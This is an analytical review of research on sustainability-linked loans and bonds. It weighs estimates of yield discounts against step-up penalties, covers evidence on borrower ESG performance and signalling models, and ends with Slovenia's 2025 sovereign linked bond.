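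*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) helps explain why the gap was so large to begin with. This rewritten version of the paper covers 5,600 facilities from 2016 to 2024 and finds that banks mostly give linked loans to safer companies. When a company's probability of default is one percentage point higher, its loan is about 3.9 percentage points less likely to be sustainability-linked. The 2023 version found no difference in risk, so the result depends on the sample or the method. The new version focuses on the banks, and its plan no longer includes a test of margins, so the 2023 pricing result is still based on loans signed by the end of 2021.

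Fees may make linked loans more expensive overall. When Kim and colleagues added all the fees to the margin in their 2024 draft, linked loans cost 13 basis points more than ordinary ones if their terms were public and 18 more if they weren't. In the 2025 version, they also estimate an extra cost of up to 18 basis points and attribute it mainly to fees. On these estimates, a borrower that earned a 5-basis-point discount every year would still pay 8 to 13 basis points more than for an ordinary loan. Part of the extra cost could come from setting up and monitoring the targets, and part could reflect unmeasured differences between the loans, since the researchers couldn't assign the labels at random.

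By contrast, in a comparison of linked and ordinary loans to the same borrowers between 2016 and 2024, the average margin was about 30 basis points lower on linked loans. It was 41 basis points lower in Europe, and there was no discount in the United States. The overall gap is several times what a typical ratchet could save, so it would have to come from something else, such as European banks competing for this kind of lending. The comparison also includes loans from 2022 to 2024, which the studies ending in 2021 leave out. European borrowers may therefore have obtained a real discount on some of these loans, but the evidence for a general discount is weak.

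### Borrowers rarely improve more than similar companies

If the ratchet changed what companies do, their performance should improve after signing in the areas that the loan's indicators cover. Du and colleagues (2023) tested this using 1,171 indicators, about a third of them on climate and greenhouse gases, from 566 loan facilities. They matched each indicator to a category in RepRisk, a database of negative ESG events reported by outside sources, and compared equal periods before and after the loan. Negative events became more frequent after signing.

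I̶t is easy to read too much into that increase.

RepRisk records bad publicity, and a company could meet its emissions target while attracting more criticism. The main test also compared borrowers only with their own past. But a second test compared 293 borrowers with 1,861 companies from the same countries and industries, using three different ESG ratings, and again found no improvement.

Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different database. Companies that signed linked loans had better ESG scores than others before signing. Those with public loan terms kept their high scores but did not improve further. Scores fell at companies with undisclosed terms, by 2.5 to 3 points in the 2024 draft, or about half of their initial lead. These companies' direct carbon dioxide emissions also rose relative to those of similar companies.

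The results for transparent borrowers are less settled. One test in the 2024 draft matched each borrower to a similar company and found a significant rise in the borrowers' overall ESG scores but no change in their emissions. The 2025 version reports no evidence of improvement in either group. Kim and colleagues also found that transparent loans were less likely to be renegotiated when the borrower had improved more, which may mean that these borrowers valued the discount enough to keep the contract unchanged.

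Other researchers have found improvements. Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova (2023), discussed by Kim and colleagues, found that European companies' ESG performance rose after they took out sustainability-linked or green loans. Danisman, Oberoi and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Lending Relationships and the Effectiveness of Commitments in Sustainability-Linked Loans*, found that loans with more indicators led to better performance, especially on the environment, when the borrower already had a relationship with the bank. A bank that knows its client well may choose better indicators or watch them more closely, so a loan's design could matter even if the average loan changes little.

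None of these studies isolates the effect of the ratchet's size. A company might fail to improve because the penalty was too small, because the target was too easy, or because it was already doing well. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare loans with similar targets and different ratchets, which is difficult because so few contracts disclose the ratchet's size.

### Why banks and borrowers sign anyway

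Companies that take sustainability-linked loans are larger on average than other borrowers, with sales of $9.2 billion against $6.3 billion, and more of them are listed on a stock exchange (47% against 21%). They also tend to borrow more often from banks they have used before. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 version, 60% of the lead banks on a linked loan had led an earlier loan to the same company within five years, compared with 51% on similar ordinary loans.

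Borrowers' motives are harder to establish. Kim and colleagues think that transparent borrowers want a bank to certify commitments they have already made, and that the others mostly want the label. The higher fees and the stock market's more favorable response to loans with public terms support the idea that borrowers value something other than the interest rate. If banks had been pushing these loans on indifferent clients, they would presumably have had to make the loans cheaper. Existing relationships between banks and borrowers are consistent with either motive, because a bank that knows its client can monitor it more easily but can also relabel an old credit line with little effort.

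Banks have their own reasons to make sustainability-linked loans. Many have promised to provide a certain amount of sustainable finance, and a linked loan can count towards the total without restricting what the client does with the money. In the 2026 version of their paper, Du and colleagues find that banks are more likely to make these loans if they are large or tie their executives' pay to ESG measures. Kleymenova, Li and Li (2025), in *Financial Innovation via Sustainable Lending*, find that multinational banks, especially the leading ones, offer them more often than domestic banks. Both findings are consistent with banks using the loans to meet their own goals, but large banks may also be better equipped to arrange complicated contracts.

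A bank may also hope to improve its reputation. Huang, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *The ESG washing in banks*, found that banks with poor ESG records gave companies with good ones lower margins and longer maturities, and that the stock market generally reacted positively. The study covers syndicated lending in general, so it shows only that some banks will accept less favourable terms to be associated with well-regarded clients.

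In 2023 Du and colleagues reported that banks attracted more deposits after making sustainability-linked loans, and concluded that lenders received most of the benefit. With data to 2024, however, they find that these banks lost deposits on average compared with other banks. Early lenders still gained deposits but later ones lost them, which the researchers attribute to growing suspicion of greenwashing. Most depositors probably never hear about a bank's linked loans, though, so other differences between the banks could be responsible.

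Fewer borrowers now seem to want sustainability-linked loans. The number of deals fell by 42% in 2025, to 486, according to Byrne's *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown*. Slaughter and May had already reported complaints from borrowers that the discount didn't justify the work, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had called the adjustments "de minimis". Byrne's figures imply an average deal of about $800 million. A 5-basis-point discount on that amount saves at most $400,000 a year, before the borrower pays for outside verification and any extra fees.

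## Whether issuers of sustainability-linked bonds pay a lower yield

Estimates of the yield discount on sustainability-linked bonds range from about 1 basis point to more than 100. If the high estimates are right, a company can miss its target, pay the step-up and still save money. The low estimates imply a saving of less than $100,000 a year on a $500 million bond. Researchers disagree mainly because they can't observe the yield the same company would have paid on an ordinary bond issued the same day, and each team estimates it differently.

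### Two bonds from one company, sold at different times

*Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compared each linked bond with an ordinary bond from the same company. The two bonds had to have the same currency, coupon type (fixed or floating) and rank among the company's debts, as well as similar early-repayment terms. Their maturities could differ by up to three years and their issue dates by up to five. Where several ordinary bonds qualified, the researchers chose the closest in issue date, maturity and size. This produced 145 pairs from 115 companies, with linked bonds sold up to June 2022.

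At the time of sale, the sustainability-linked bonds yielded 2.62% on average and the ordinary ones 2.71%, a discount of 9.1 basis points. This difference isn't statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five if linked bonds had no real discount. Adjusting for interest rates and credit conditions on each sale date increased the discount to 21.6 basis points. It was 18.7 after further adjustment for differences in date, size and maturity. Both adjusted figures are statistically significant.

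The 9 basis points are an average of two opposite results. The 91 linked bonds from 2021 yielded 34 basis points less than their partners, while the 44 from the first half of 2022 yielded 42 more. Interest rates rose in 2022, so a company selling a bond that spring had to pay more than a year or two earlier, with or without a sustainability target. Once Kölbel and Lambillon adjusted for this, the 2022 bonds showed no significant difference, but the 2021 bonds still had a discount of at least 31 basis points. The researchers suspect that uncertainty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped end the discount.

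In a January 2022 draft, Kölbel and Lambillon used 102 pairs, with linked bonds sold up to the end of 2021, and found a discount of 29.2 basis points. Leaving the 2022 bonds out of their later sample gives about 31 basis points, so the estimate seems to have fallen from 29 to 9 almost entirely because they added six months of bonds. Their February 2023 version kept the 9-basis-point figure.

### The "free lunch"

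A yield discount is most valuable to a company that doesn't intend to meet its target. Kölbel and Lambillon calculated that the average issuer saved $7.1 million over the life of its bond and would pay at most $4.1 million in step-ups. They called the $3 million difference a "free lunch" because the issuer would keep it even after missing every target, which means a company could sell these bonds purely to save money.

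They calculated the saving by multiplying the yield difference by the bond's size and its life in years, and the penalty by multiplying the step-up by the bond's size and the number of years the step-up would apply. They assumed that the company was certain to miss its target, and they used the raw discount of 9.1 basis points instead of the larger adjusted one. Both choices make it harder for the saving to exceed the penalty.

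Even so, the interest saved exceeded the potential penalty for only 64 of the 145 bonds (44%). At the sample averages, a yield discount of 9.1 basis points over 7.1 years saves the issuer about 65 basis points of the bond's face value, while a step-up of 25.7 basis points over 3.0 years costs it about 77. An issuer with these terms that missed its target would therefore lose about $0.5 million on the average bond of $408 million, before discounting to present value.

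The average gain in dollars must then come from large, long-dated bonds that also had large discounts. A few such pairs can dominate the average, and a large discount in any one of them may have nothing to do with sustainability. The average issue date in the sample is March 2020 for ordinary bonds, when the pandemic was disrupting markets, and September 2021 for linked bonds, when markets were much calmer. A company that sold a large linked bond in the calmer period would appear to have saved millions, whatever investors thought of its target.

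On the adjusted estimate, issuers still save more than they could pay in penalties. A yield discount of 21.6 basis points over 7.1 years comes to about 153 basis points of face value, twice the maximum penalty. This result depends on how well the adjustment accounts for everything that changed between the two bond sales.

### A lower yield can be fair pricing

Berrada and colleagues object to calling the whole difference in yield a discount. Even an investor who cares only about money should accept a lower starting yield on a linked bond, because the bond may pay more later. If investors pay a fair price for that possibility, the issuer gains nothing on average.

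For example, given a maximum penalty of 13 basis points a year and a 31% chance of a miss, an investor in General Mills' sustainability-linked bond should have been willing to accept a yield about 4 basis points lower than on an ordinary General Mills bond. A researcher comparing the two yields would report that difference as a discount, but the company's expected penalty would have cancelled the saving, so Berrada and colleagues call such a discount an "illusion".

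The objection can't explain all of the 9 basis points, though it is right about what a yield comparison measures. In Kölbel and Lambillon's sample, the average step-up, spread over the average bond's life, is about 11 basis points a year. If the chance of missing the target is between 14% and 39%, the range that Feldhütter and colleagues estimate, fair compensation for the possible step-up would be roughly 2 to 4 basis points, which leaves 5 to 7 unexplained. The objection doesn't refute the free lunch either, because that calculation already assumes the issuer pays the full penalty.

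### The mispricing level

To test whether a linked bond's price is fair, Berrada and colleagues compare it with two limits. The lower bound is what the bond would be worth if the company were certain to meet its target, so that investors never received a step-up. The upper bound is what it would be worth if the company were certain to miss. The mispricing level is the position of the actual price between them:

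Mispricing level = (price − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

If an ordinary General Mills bond with a 2.25% coupon would have sold at its face value of 100, the lower bound for the sustainability-linked bond is 100. The maximum penalty adds 1.16, so the upper bound is 101.16. If investors had paid 101.5 (an illustrative price), the mispricing level would have been 1.5 ÷ 1.16, or about 1.3. The bond's payments would have been worth less than that price even if every step-up were certain. The yield would have been about 17 basis points below the ordinary bond's, compared with 13 at the upper bound.

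A level between 0 and 1 is consistent with a fair price. If investors care only about the average payment, the level equals the probability they assign to the issuer missing its target, so a price of 100.36 would imply a 31% chance. A level below 0 means the linked bond was cheaper than an ordinary one, even though it could never pay less. A level above 1 may reflect a mistake by investors, or they may knowingly pay extra for the environmental improvement they expect the bond to produce.

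Berrada and colleagues could calculate the level for 146 of the 336 bonds they had identified. Of these, 36% were above 1, which they count as overpriced, and 53% were below 0. The remaining 11% fell within the range for a fair price. The average level was −0.78 and the median −0.22. On General Mills' figures, these levels would mean yields about 10 and 3 basis points higher than on an ordinary bond, so the typical issuer in this sample got no discount.

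The levels range from −27 to 36, which is hard to take at face value, since a level of 36 would have put General Mills' bond at about 142. The scatter more likely comes from errors in the lower bound. Berrada and colleagues calculate that bound from average yields on bonds with the same credit rating, currency and industry, rather than from other bonds by the same issuer. Feldhütter and colleagues point out that companies with the same rating can pay quite different yields. If the average were 20 basis points too high for General Mills, its lower bound would shift by about 1.8, which is more than the distance between the two bounds. The same error would distort the level even more for bonds with smaller penalties, because it is divided by a shorter distance.

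Some evidence suggests that the measure picks up real overpricing. Bonds whose mispricing level was one standard deviation (about 8) higher returned roughly 0.56 percentage points less over the 20 trading days after the sale. Berrada and colleagues conclude that the secondary market, where investors trade bonds with each other, largely corrects the mispricing within that time.

The size of the fall suggests otherwise. On a bond with the sample's average penalty, a rise of 8 in the level is about 7 per 100 of face value, so a fall of 0.56 would correct less than a tenth of that. Bonds with extreme levels probably have smaller penalties than average, which would narrow the gap, but much of the measured mispricing was probably not real. The issue price is also used to calculate both the mispricing level and the later return, so any error in recording it would create part of the pattern.

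### Yields on the same day

Researchers can use secondary-market prices to avoid comparing bonds across different years. Every day, Feldhütter and colleagues compared the yield spread of each sustainability-linked bond, the part of its yield above a risk-free rate, with the spreads of two ordinary bonds from the same company. Usually one of the ordinary bonds matured earlier than the linked bond and the other matured later.

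Suppose a linked bond has six years left, and the same company's ordinary bonds have spreads of 1.00% at five years and 1.30% at eight. A straight line between them gives 1.10% at six years. If the linked bond's spread is 1.05%, its yield discount that day is 5 basis points. The sample contained 75 linked bonds from 41 companies and more than 24,000 daily comparisons between April 2020 and March 2024.

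The yield discount on a sustainability-linked bond can combine what investors pay for the sustainability label with what they pay for a possible step-up in interest. To separate the two, Feldhütter and colleagues looked at 24 bonds whose issuers must give money to charity or buy carbon offsets if they miss the target. Investors receive the same payments whether or not the issuer meets the target, so any discount should reflect the label alone, provided the bonds being compared are equally easy to trade. The discount averaged 1.9 basis points.

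The researchers then estimated how much the label was worth on the bonds with a coupon step-up. They measured how the discount on the 24 donation and offset bonds varied with the issuer's size, credit rating, ESG rating and other characteristics, and applied the same relationship to the issuers of the step-up bonds. This gave an average discount of 1.2 basis points, close to the 3.4 basis points that Feldhütter and Pedersen had found earlier for green bonds.

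The donation test isolates the effect of the label better than any other method so far, but it covers only 18 companies. Most of the largest are Japanese, including Ajinomoto and Shiseido, whereas most issuers of bonds with coupon step-ups are from elsewhere. The company characteristics explain only about 18% of the variation in the discount. Investors who buy bonds with donation clauses may also differ from other investors. Some issuers told the researchers that they chose donations because a step-up rewards investors when the company misses its target, or because accounting rules might force investors to treat a bond with a step-up as a derivative.

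### What investors paid for the step-up

Feldhütter and colleagues also converted the yields into prices. Per $100 of face value, an ordinary bond with the same coupon would have been worth $90.93 on average, and the label would have raised this to $90.99. The linked bonds traded at $91.51, so investors paid $0.58 more for them, of which $0.06 was for the label and $0.52 was for the chance of extra interest.

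The possible step-up payments added up to about $1.04, which was $0.46 more than the price gain. This suggests that a company certain to miss its target would, on average, have lost more from the penalty than it gained from the higher price. However, the $1.04 is not discounted for the time until the payments are due. If the average payment were four and a half years away, discounting at the bonds' average yield of 3.6% would reduce the total to about $0.89, which is still $0.31 more than the price gain.

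Investors also seem to have paid attention to the size of the penalty. Each extra dollar of possible step-up payments raised the price by between $1.07 and $1.20. That is more than a dollar that may never be paid should be worth, but the margin of error includes values well below $1. By contrast, Kölbel and Lambillon found no significant link between the step-up and the discount in their 145 pairs, although their January draft had reported larger discounts on bonds with larger step-ups. They concluded that investors valued the general idea of a sustainability-linked bond without looking closely at its terms, and that a company's first such bond benefited most.

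The $0.52 is about half of the possible payments, as if investors saw a roughly even chance of a missed target, but the estimated chance was only 14% to 39%. Feldhütter and colleagues calculate that investors paid between $0.22 and $0.42 more than the step-ups were worth on average, though the $0.22 isn't statistically significant. They interpret the excess as the price of insurance, since the bond pays more when a company's sustainability performance disappoints. If investors paid a similar excess when the bonds were first sold, it went to the issuers.

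Differences in how easily the bonds trade complicate all of these price comparisons. The linked bonds were 1.1 years old on average and the ordinary ones 5.9, and investors often pay more for newer bonds because they trade more frequently. When Feldhütter and colleagues adjusted for age and trading activity, the $0.58 gain disappeared. This would mean that investors paid nothing for the step-up, which is hard to reconcile with prices that rose with the size of the penalty. The adjustment may be unreliable because few linked bonds are as old as the ordinary bonds they were paired with. But the unadjusted $0.58 is probably more than the sustainability terms were worth.

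The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. Feldhütter and colleagues equate $0.06 with about 1.3 basis points of yield, so $0.58 corresponds to roughly 12 basis points. That estimate can be compared with Kölbel and Lambillon's 9 basis points because both include whatever investors paid for the step-up. The 1 to 2 basis points exclude that amount.

### Larger and smaller estimates

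*The Sustainium Effect and Step-up Penalties of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, by Kocyigit, Schiereck and Hachenberg, also compared bonds at issue and found a larger average discount, between 13.3 and 30.2 basis points. It matched 90 linked bonds from 2021 to 2023 with ordinary bonds from the same companies, in the same currency and with the same credit rating (or none), issued up to four years apart. The discount was smaller for bonds in euros and larger for those that the issuer could repay early.

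Kocyigit and colleagues expected bonds with a larger step-up or an earlier target date to have a larger discount, but neither made a significant difference. They see this as a reason to worry about greenwashing, because issuers apparently get the same discount for weak terms as for strict ones. However, an effect of step-up size would be hard to detect in a sample of 90 bonds, because most step-ups are around 25 basis points.

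Their review of earlier research includes even larger estimates. Ramirez and colleagues (2022) reported an average discount of 53 basis points in the EU, where the average step-up was 31. Bonacina (2022) put the discount at 36 to 104 basis points. Liberadzki and colleagues (2021) studied bonds from Tesco and found a discount even when they assumed that the step-ups were certain. By contrast, Vejarano and Swinkels (2023) found a difference of at most 5 basis points between linked and ordinary bonds with similar risks.

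The largest of these figures are implausible as a general discount for the label. A discount of 36 basis points, the bottom of Bonacina's range, would have saved General Mills $1.8 million a year on its bond from the start, compared with a step-up of $1.25 million a year from 2026. Such a large and easy gain should have attracted far more issuers, or investors should have noticed and stopped accepting the lower yield. EU issuance has fallen sharply since 2021, but a large discount could still have existed during that year's boom, when demand for sustainable debt was strong.

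Eni, the Italian oil company, paid a yield 3 to 5 basis points above the level its existing debt implied when it sold its first sustainability-linked bond, according to a market report that Berrada and colleagues quote. Companies commonly pay a little extra to attract buyers to a new bond, so this doesn't mean that the sustainability terms made Eni's borrowing more expensive. But any saving from those terms was evidently too small to offset the usual extra yield.

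### Why the estimates differ

The table sets out how each team constructed its comparison.

| Study | Linked bonds | Ordinary bonds used for comparison | Yield or price measured | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kölbel and Lambillon, January 2022 draft | 102, sold to end of 2021 | Same company, different date | At issue | 29 bp discount |
| Kölbel and Lambillon, December 2022 draft | 145, sold to June 2022 | Same company, 1.4 years apart on average | At issue | 9 bp discount, or 19 to 22 after adjustment |
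| Kocyigit and colleagues | 90, sold 2021 to 2023 | Same company, up to 4 years apart | At issue | 13 to 30 bp discount |
| Berrada and colleagues | 146, sold to February 2022 | Average for same industry, rating and currency | At issue | Price below that of an ordinary bond |
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 75, traded 2020 to 2024 | Same company, same day | After issue | 1 to 2 bp for the label, about 12 in total |

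The gap in time between the two bonds probably matters most. In Kölbel and Lambillon's data, a rise of one percentage point in the risk-free rate went with a rise of about 76 basis points in a bond's yield, so mismeasuring the change in rates between the two sales by 0.12 percentage points could create or remove the whole 9-basis-point discount. Their adjustment uses rates and credit conditions for a whole region, so it can't capture a change in investors' confidence in one company. Kocyigit and colleagues subtract a government bond yield on each date and require matching credit ratings, which helps, but a company's borrowing cost can change a good deal while its rating stays the same.

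Same-day comparison solves this problem, but Feldhütter and colleagues observe prices about a year after the sale on average, and the issuer's borrowing cost depends on what investors paid at the sale. If investors overpaid and the price then fell, the company would have kept the extra money, but later prices would show only a small yield discount. In principle, then, a large discount at issue and a small one in later trading could both be correct. Berrada and colleagues provide the best direct evidence of such a fall, but the decline they find, about half a percentage point across a very wide range of mispricing levels, is too small to explain discounts of 20 or 30 basis points on most bonds.

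The sample period explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. Those that found large discounts rely mainly on bonds from 2021, and Kölbel and Lambillon found that the discount had disappeared by 2022. The studies also include different types of bonds. Feldhütter and colleagues exclude bonds that the issuer can freely repay early, whereas 62 of the 145 pairs in Kölbel and Lambillon's study are callable. Kölbel and Lambillon's January draft and Kocyigit and colleagues found larger discounts on callable bonds. The same-day method also requires companies with several ordinary bonds outstanding and a published sustainability record. It covers only about 10% of all linked bonds, most likely from larger and better-known issuers.

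The last difference is whether the estimate includes what investors pay for the step-up. The estimates in the studies at issue do, so they would show some discount even if investors put no value on sustainability. But a fair price for the step-up would usually be only a few basis points, so it can't explain most of a 20- or 30-basis-point discount.

The same-day evidence deserves the most weight in estimating the label's value because it doesn't depend on correcting for years of changes in interest rates. It is weaker evidence of what issuers saved when they sold the bonds. They may still have received a discount of 10 basis points or more, particularly in 2021.

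### Which estimates leave the issuer ahead

The table applies each estimate to General Mills' $500 million bond. The maximum penalty on that bond is 13 basis points a year ($5.8 million in present value), and the expected penalty is 2 to 5 basis points ($0.8 million to $2.3 million). The savings in the table assume the same ten-year life and a discount rate of 2.25%. They are illustrations, since none of the studies estimates what General Mills saved.

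| Estimate | Yield discount | Present value of the saving | Covers the expected penalty? | Covers the maximum penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues, average mispricing level | −10 bp (a higher yield) | −$4.5 million | No | No |
| Kölbel and Lambillon, bonds from 2022 after adjustment | No significant discount | About $0 | No | No |
| Feldhütter and colleagues, label only | 1 to 2 bp | $0.5 million to $0.8 million | At best just | No |
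| Kölbel and Lambillon, all bonds before adjustment | 9 bp | $4.1 million | Yes | No |
| Feldhütter and colleagues, label and step-up | About 12 bp | $5.3 million | Yes | No |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 13 to 30 bp | $5.9 million to $13.5 million | Yes | Yes, but barely at 13 bp |
| Kölbel and Lambillon, all bonds after adjustment | 19 to 22 bp | $8.3 million to $9.6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Kölbel and Lambillon, January 2022 draft | 29 bp | $13.0 million | Yes | Yes |

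The label-only row probably makes the issuer's position look worse than it is. If investors also pay a fair price for the possible step-up, that payment covers the expected penalty and the issuer keeps the 1 to 2 basis points as a gain. The issuer's gain would be smaller than the expected penalty only if investors paid little or nothing for the step-up, which is what the results adjusted for ease of trading imply.

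A company that expects to meet its target therefore comes out ahead under most of these estimates, before paying for any extra effort. A company that is certain to miss comes out ahead only under estimates of 13 basis points or more that compare bonds sold in different years. This is weak evidence that issuers generally save more than the penalty costs them, although some that sold bonds in 2021 may well have done so. None of the samples in the table extends beyond March 2024. If a company now receives only the label's 1 to 2 basis points on top of a fair price for the step-up, it gains about $60,000 to $95,000 a year on a $500 million bond, from which it must pay for outside verification.

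## What issuers gain besides a lower yield

A gain of $60,000 to $95,000 a year on a $500 million bond hardly explains why a large company would take on a sustainability target and risk a penalty. The company may hope the bond will convince investors that it is serious about the target, or attract buyers who would have ignored an ordinary bond.

### When a promise tells investors something

Announcing an emissions target costs nothing, so a company with no plan to meet one can make the same announcement as a company that has already started work. Investors can learn from a promise only if it costs committed companies less than others. Economists call such a promise a signal. A step-up can be a signal because a committed company is less likely to have to pay it.

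General Mills' 25-basis-point step-up amounts to about 13 basis points a year if the company is certain to miss its target. Suppose a committed company has a 14% chance of missing and an uncommitted one 39%, the averages that Feldhütter and colleagues estimate with and without extra effort. The expected penalty is then about 2 basis points a year for the committed company and 5 for the uncommitted one. If investors accept a yield 3 or 4 basis points lower, only the committed company gains by selling the bond, so the sale itself tells investors something. If they accept 9 basis points less, both companies gain and the sale tells them nothing. (The example ignores the cost of effort, as if the committed company would make the effort anyway.)

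This works only if the penalty is conditional. If every issuer paid an extra 5 basis points a year regardless of its emissions, the charge would give neither company a reason to improve.

### The signalling model

Berrada and colleagues extend their pricing model to examine when a sustainability-linked bond separates committed companies from the rest. In the extension, a company can spend f on effort that raises its chance of meeting the target from p₀ to p₁. If investors value a met target at d and the interest rate over the model's single period is R, they will pay up to (p₁ − p₀)d ÷ (1 + R) extra for the bond.

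If that extra payment exceeds f, any company can profit by selling a linked bond and doing the work, so all of them do, and investors can't tell which ones care about the environment. If the payment is less than f, a company that cares only about money sells an ordinary bond, and only a company willing to bear the shortfall sells a linked one. In this model, then, a linked bond is a signal only if it leaves the issuer worse off financially.

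The model also assumes that the incentive condition holds, meaning that the penalty, G, is large enough to make the issuer do the work. Putting the two requirements together gives a range for the cost of effort:

(p₁ − p₀)d ÷ (1 + R) < f < (p₁ − p₀)G ÷ (1 + R)

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the model with an example in which effort raises the chance of meeting the target from 20% to 80% and the interest rate is 5%. With those values, investors who think a met target is worth $10 million would pay $5.7 million extra for the bond. If the effort costs $8 million, a committed issuer gives up $2.3 million to prove its commitment, and the penalty for missing the target has to exceed $14 million to make the effort worthwhile once the bond is sold.

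With a penalty of only $5 million, an uncommitted company could collect the $5.7 million, skip the work and expect to pay $2.9 million more in penalties than a company that did the work. Investors who foresaw this would pay nothing extra, and the bond would stop working as a signal.

### Whether 25 basis points is enough

General Mills' step-up has a maximum penalty of about $5.8 million. Doubling the pace of its emissions cuts would have reduced its estimated chance of missing the target from 31% to 7%, saving about $1.4 million in expected penalties. The step-up therefore gives the company a financial incentive to double its pace only if the extra effort costs less than $1.4 million.

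The bond can be a signal only if the effort also costs more than investors pay for it. If they pay only the label's 1 to 2 basis points, or $0.5 million to $0.8 million, the bond can separate the two kinds of company when the effort costs between roughly $0.8 million and $1.4 million. This narrow range disappears if the yield discount is 9 basis points, because 5 to 7 of those basis points exceed fair compensation for the possible step-up. That excess is worth $2.2 million to $3.1 million, more than the penalty the company could expect to avoid.

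Other benefits make it even harder to tell committed companies from uncommitted ones. In the first example, with a discount of 3 or 4 basis points, the uncommitted company loses only 1 or 2 basis points a year by selling a linked bond, or $50,000 to $100,000 on $500 million. Good publicity could easily be worth more than that. A benefit that any issuer can get gives uncommitted companies a reason to sell the bonds too.

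Investors rarely know what the effort costs, so it is hard for them to tell which case applies. Berrada and colleagues recommend that issuers disclose this cost in the prospectus.

### The first bond gets the largest discount

Kölbel and Lambillon find that the yield discount is significantly larger on an issuer's first linked bond than on its later ones. The issuer's ESG profile and the type of target make no significant difference to the discount. Kölbel and Lambillon think investors respond to the existence of a contract with a penalty and outside scrutiny, which makes a linked bond more credible than a pledge alone. This would explain the larger discount on first bonds, since a second bond with a similar target gives investors little new information.

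Timing may also explain part of it, because a company's first bond comes before its later ones and discounts in this sample were much larger in 2021 than in 2022. Research on green bonds is mixed. Fatica, Panzica and Rancan (2021), whose work Berrada and colleagues review, found that repeat issuers received an additional discount, apparently because they had built a reputation. But Kim (2025), in *Financial Incentives for US Corporate Green Bonds*, found that repeat issuers gained less.

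Even if the effect is real, it is evidence only that investors believed the signal. In their January 2022 draft, Kölbel and Lambillon described linked bonds as a costly signal if the company pays for the improvement, and as a way for investors to have an impact if investors pay for it. A large discount on the first bond means investors are paying, and an uncommitted company can collect that discount as easily as a committed one.

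### Share prices after a bond sale

If shareholders value the commitment, a company's share price should rise when it sells a linked bond. Berrada and colleagues compared issuers' shares with their home stock markets from the day of the sale to five trading days later. Across 99 bonds, the shares beat the market by an average of 0.67%.

The rise was larger when the bond was both large relative to the company and overpriced by Berrada and colleagues' measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in both relative size and overpricing went with a further gain of 0.92%. This pattern did not appear in the days before the sale or in the following week. They interpret it as a transfer from bondholders, who pay too much, to shareholders, who keep the difference.

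A transfer from bond investors to shareholders probably explains no more than about half of the 0.92%. One standard deviation of bond size is about 8% of the company's stock market value, and one standard deviation of the mispricing level is roughly 6% of face value at the sample's average penalty. If investors overpaid by 6% on a bond that size, shareholders would gain about 0.5% of the company's stock market value. The true transfer is likely smaller, because the mispricing level probably overstates how much investors overpaid.

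The average rise of 0.67% is even harder to attribute to bondholders. The median bond in the sample equals 2.7% of its issuer's market value. At that ratio, a company selling $500 million of bonds would be worth about $18.5 billion, and a 0.67% rise would add $124 million. That is about a quarter of the bond's face value and more than twenty times General Mills' maximum penalty. Shareholders may have been rewarding the company's commitment. But shares often move by several percent in a week for other reasons, and 99 bonds is a small sample.

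If the reward is real, it also undermines the signal. An uncommitted company would happily risk a $5.8 million penalty for $124 million.

Other evidence points the other way. Aswani and Rajgopal (2022) found negative or insignificant share-price reactions to green and sustainability-linked bonds, according to a review of earlier work by Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*

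### Share prices after a loan announcement

Auzepy and colleagues ran a similar test on linked loans signed between 2017 and 2022. EU borrowers' share prices barely reacted. American borrowers' shares did 0.49% worse than expected around the announcement, and the reaction was particularly negative for loans with environmental indicators. Reactions were also worse for loans with more indicators.

They suggest that American investors may doubt the value of ESG goals in general, or suspect greenwashing. The design of the loans gives investors some reason for doubt. Auzepy and colleagues scored each loan from 0 to 6 on features such as whether its indicators were measurable, relevant to the business and checked by an outsider, and the average was 3.47. Only 15% of the loans had a clear benchmark for judging the target, and 42% used indicators that an accounting standard for the borrower's industry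 does not treat as financially material. About 17% offered a discount with no penalty. An uncommitted borrower can sign such a loan and lose almost nothing if it misses the target, so signing one is weak evidence of commitment.

Kim and colleagues found that share prices reacted better to loans with public terms. This is consistent with the American result, because one group of loans can get a better reaction than another even if the average reaction is zero or negative. If the loans with public terms mainly certify commitments the borrower has already made, shareholders may be rewarding a good record rather than the prospect of improvement.

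### Slovenia's order book

In June 2025 Slovenia became the first European government to sell a sustainability-linked bond. It raised €1 billion for ten years at a coupon of 3.125% and received more than €6.5 billion of orders, according to GOV.SI's announcement *The Republic of Slovenia* (2025). If Slovenia fails to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 35% between 2005 and 2030, the final coupon rises by 50 basis points. If it cuts them by 45%, the final coupon falls by 50 basis points.

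Because only one coupon changes, missing the target would cost Slovenia €5 million in 2035, or about 4 basis points a year over the life of the bond. The Slovenian Ministry of Finance's *Slovenia issued Europe's first sovereign sustainability-linked bond* (2025) puts the adjustment at 1.6% of total interest. Slovenia had already adopted a national target of 35% to 45%, so the bond added a small financial penalty to an existing policy.

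The ministry says the bond broadened its investor base. S&P Global, whose ratings arm assessed the bond's framework for the government, says the bond attracted diverse investors and was priced favourably. Neither says how many buyers were new or compares the bond with an ordinary one.

Slovenia's other bonds provide a rough comparison. GOV.SI's *Slovenia successfully issued a new 10-year EUR bond* (2026) describes the ten-year bond of January 2026, and its *Slovenia successfully reopened existing March 2036 bond via the international markets* (2026) describes the sale of more of that bond a month later. The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia issues 30-year bond* (2025) covers an earlier 30-year bond.

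| Bond | Raised | Orders (at least) | Orders ÷ amount raised | Bought by asset managers | Bought by banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-year, January 2025 | €1 billion | €2.1 billion | 2.1 | 55% | 10% |
| Linked 10-year, June 2025 | €1 billion | €6.5 billion | 6.5 | 54% | 17% |
| Ordinary 10-year, January 2026 | €1.75 billion | €10 billion | 5.7 | 28% | 43% |
| More of the same bond, February 2026 | €750 million | €6.8 billion | 9.1 | 32% | 41% |

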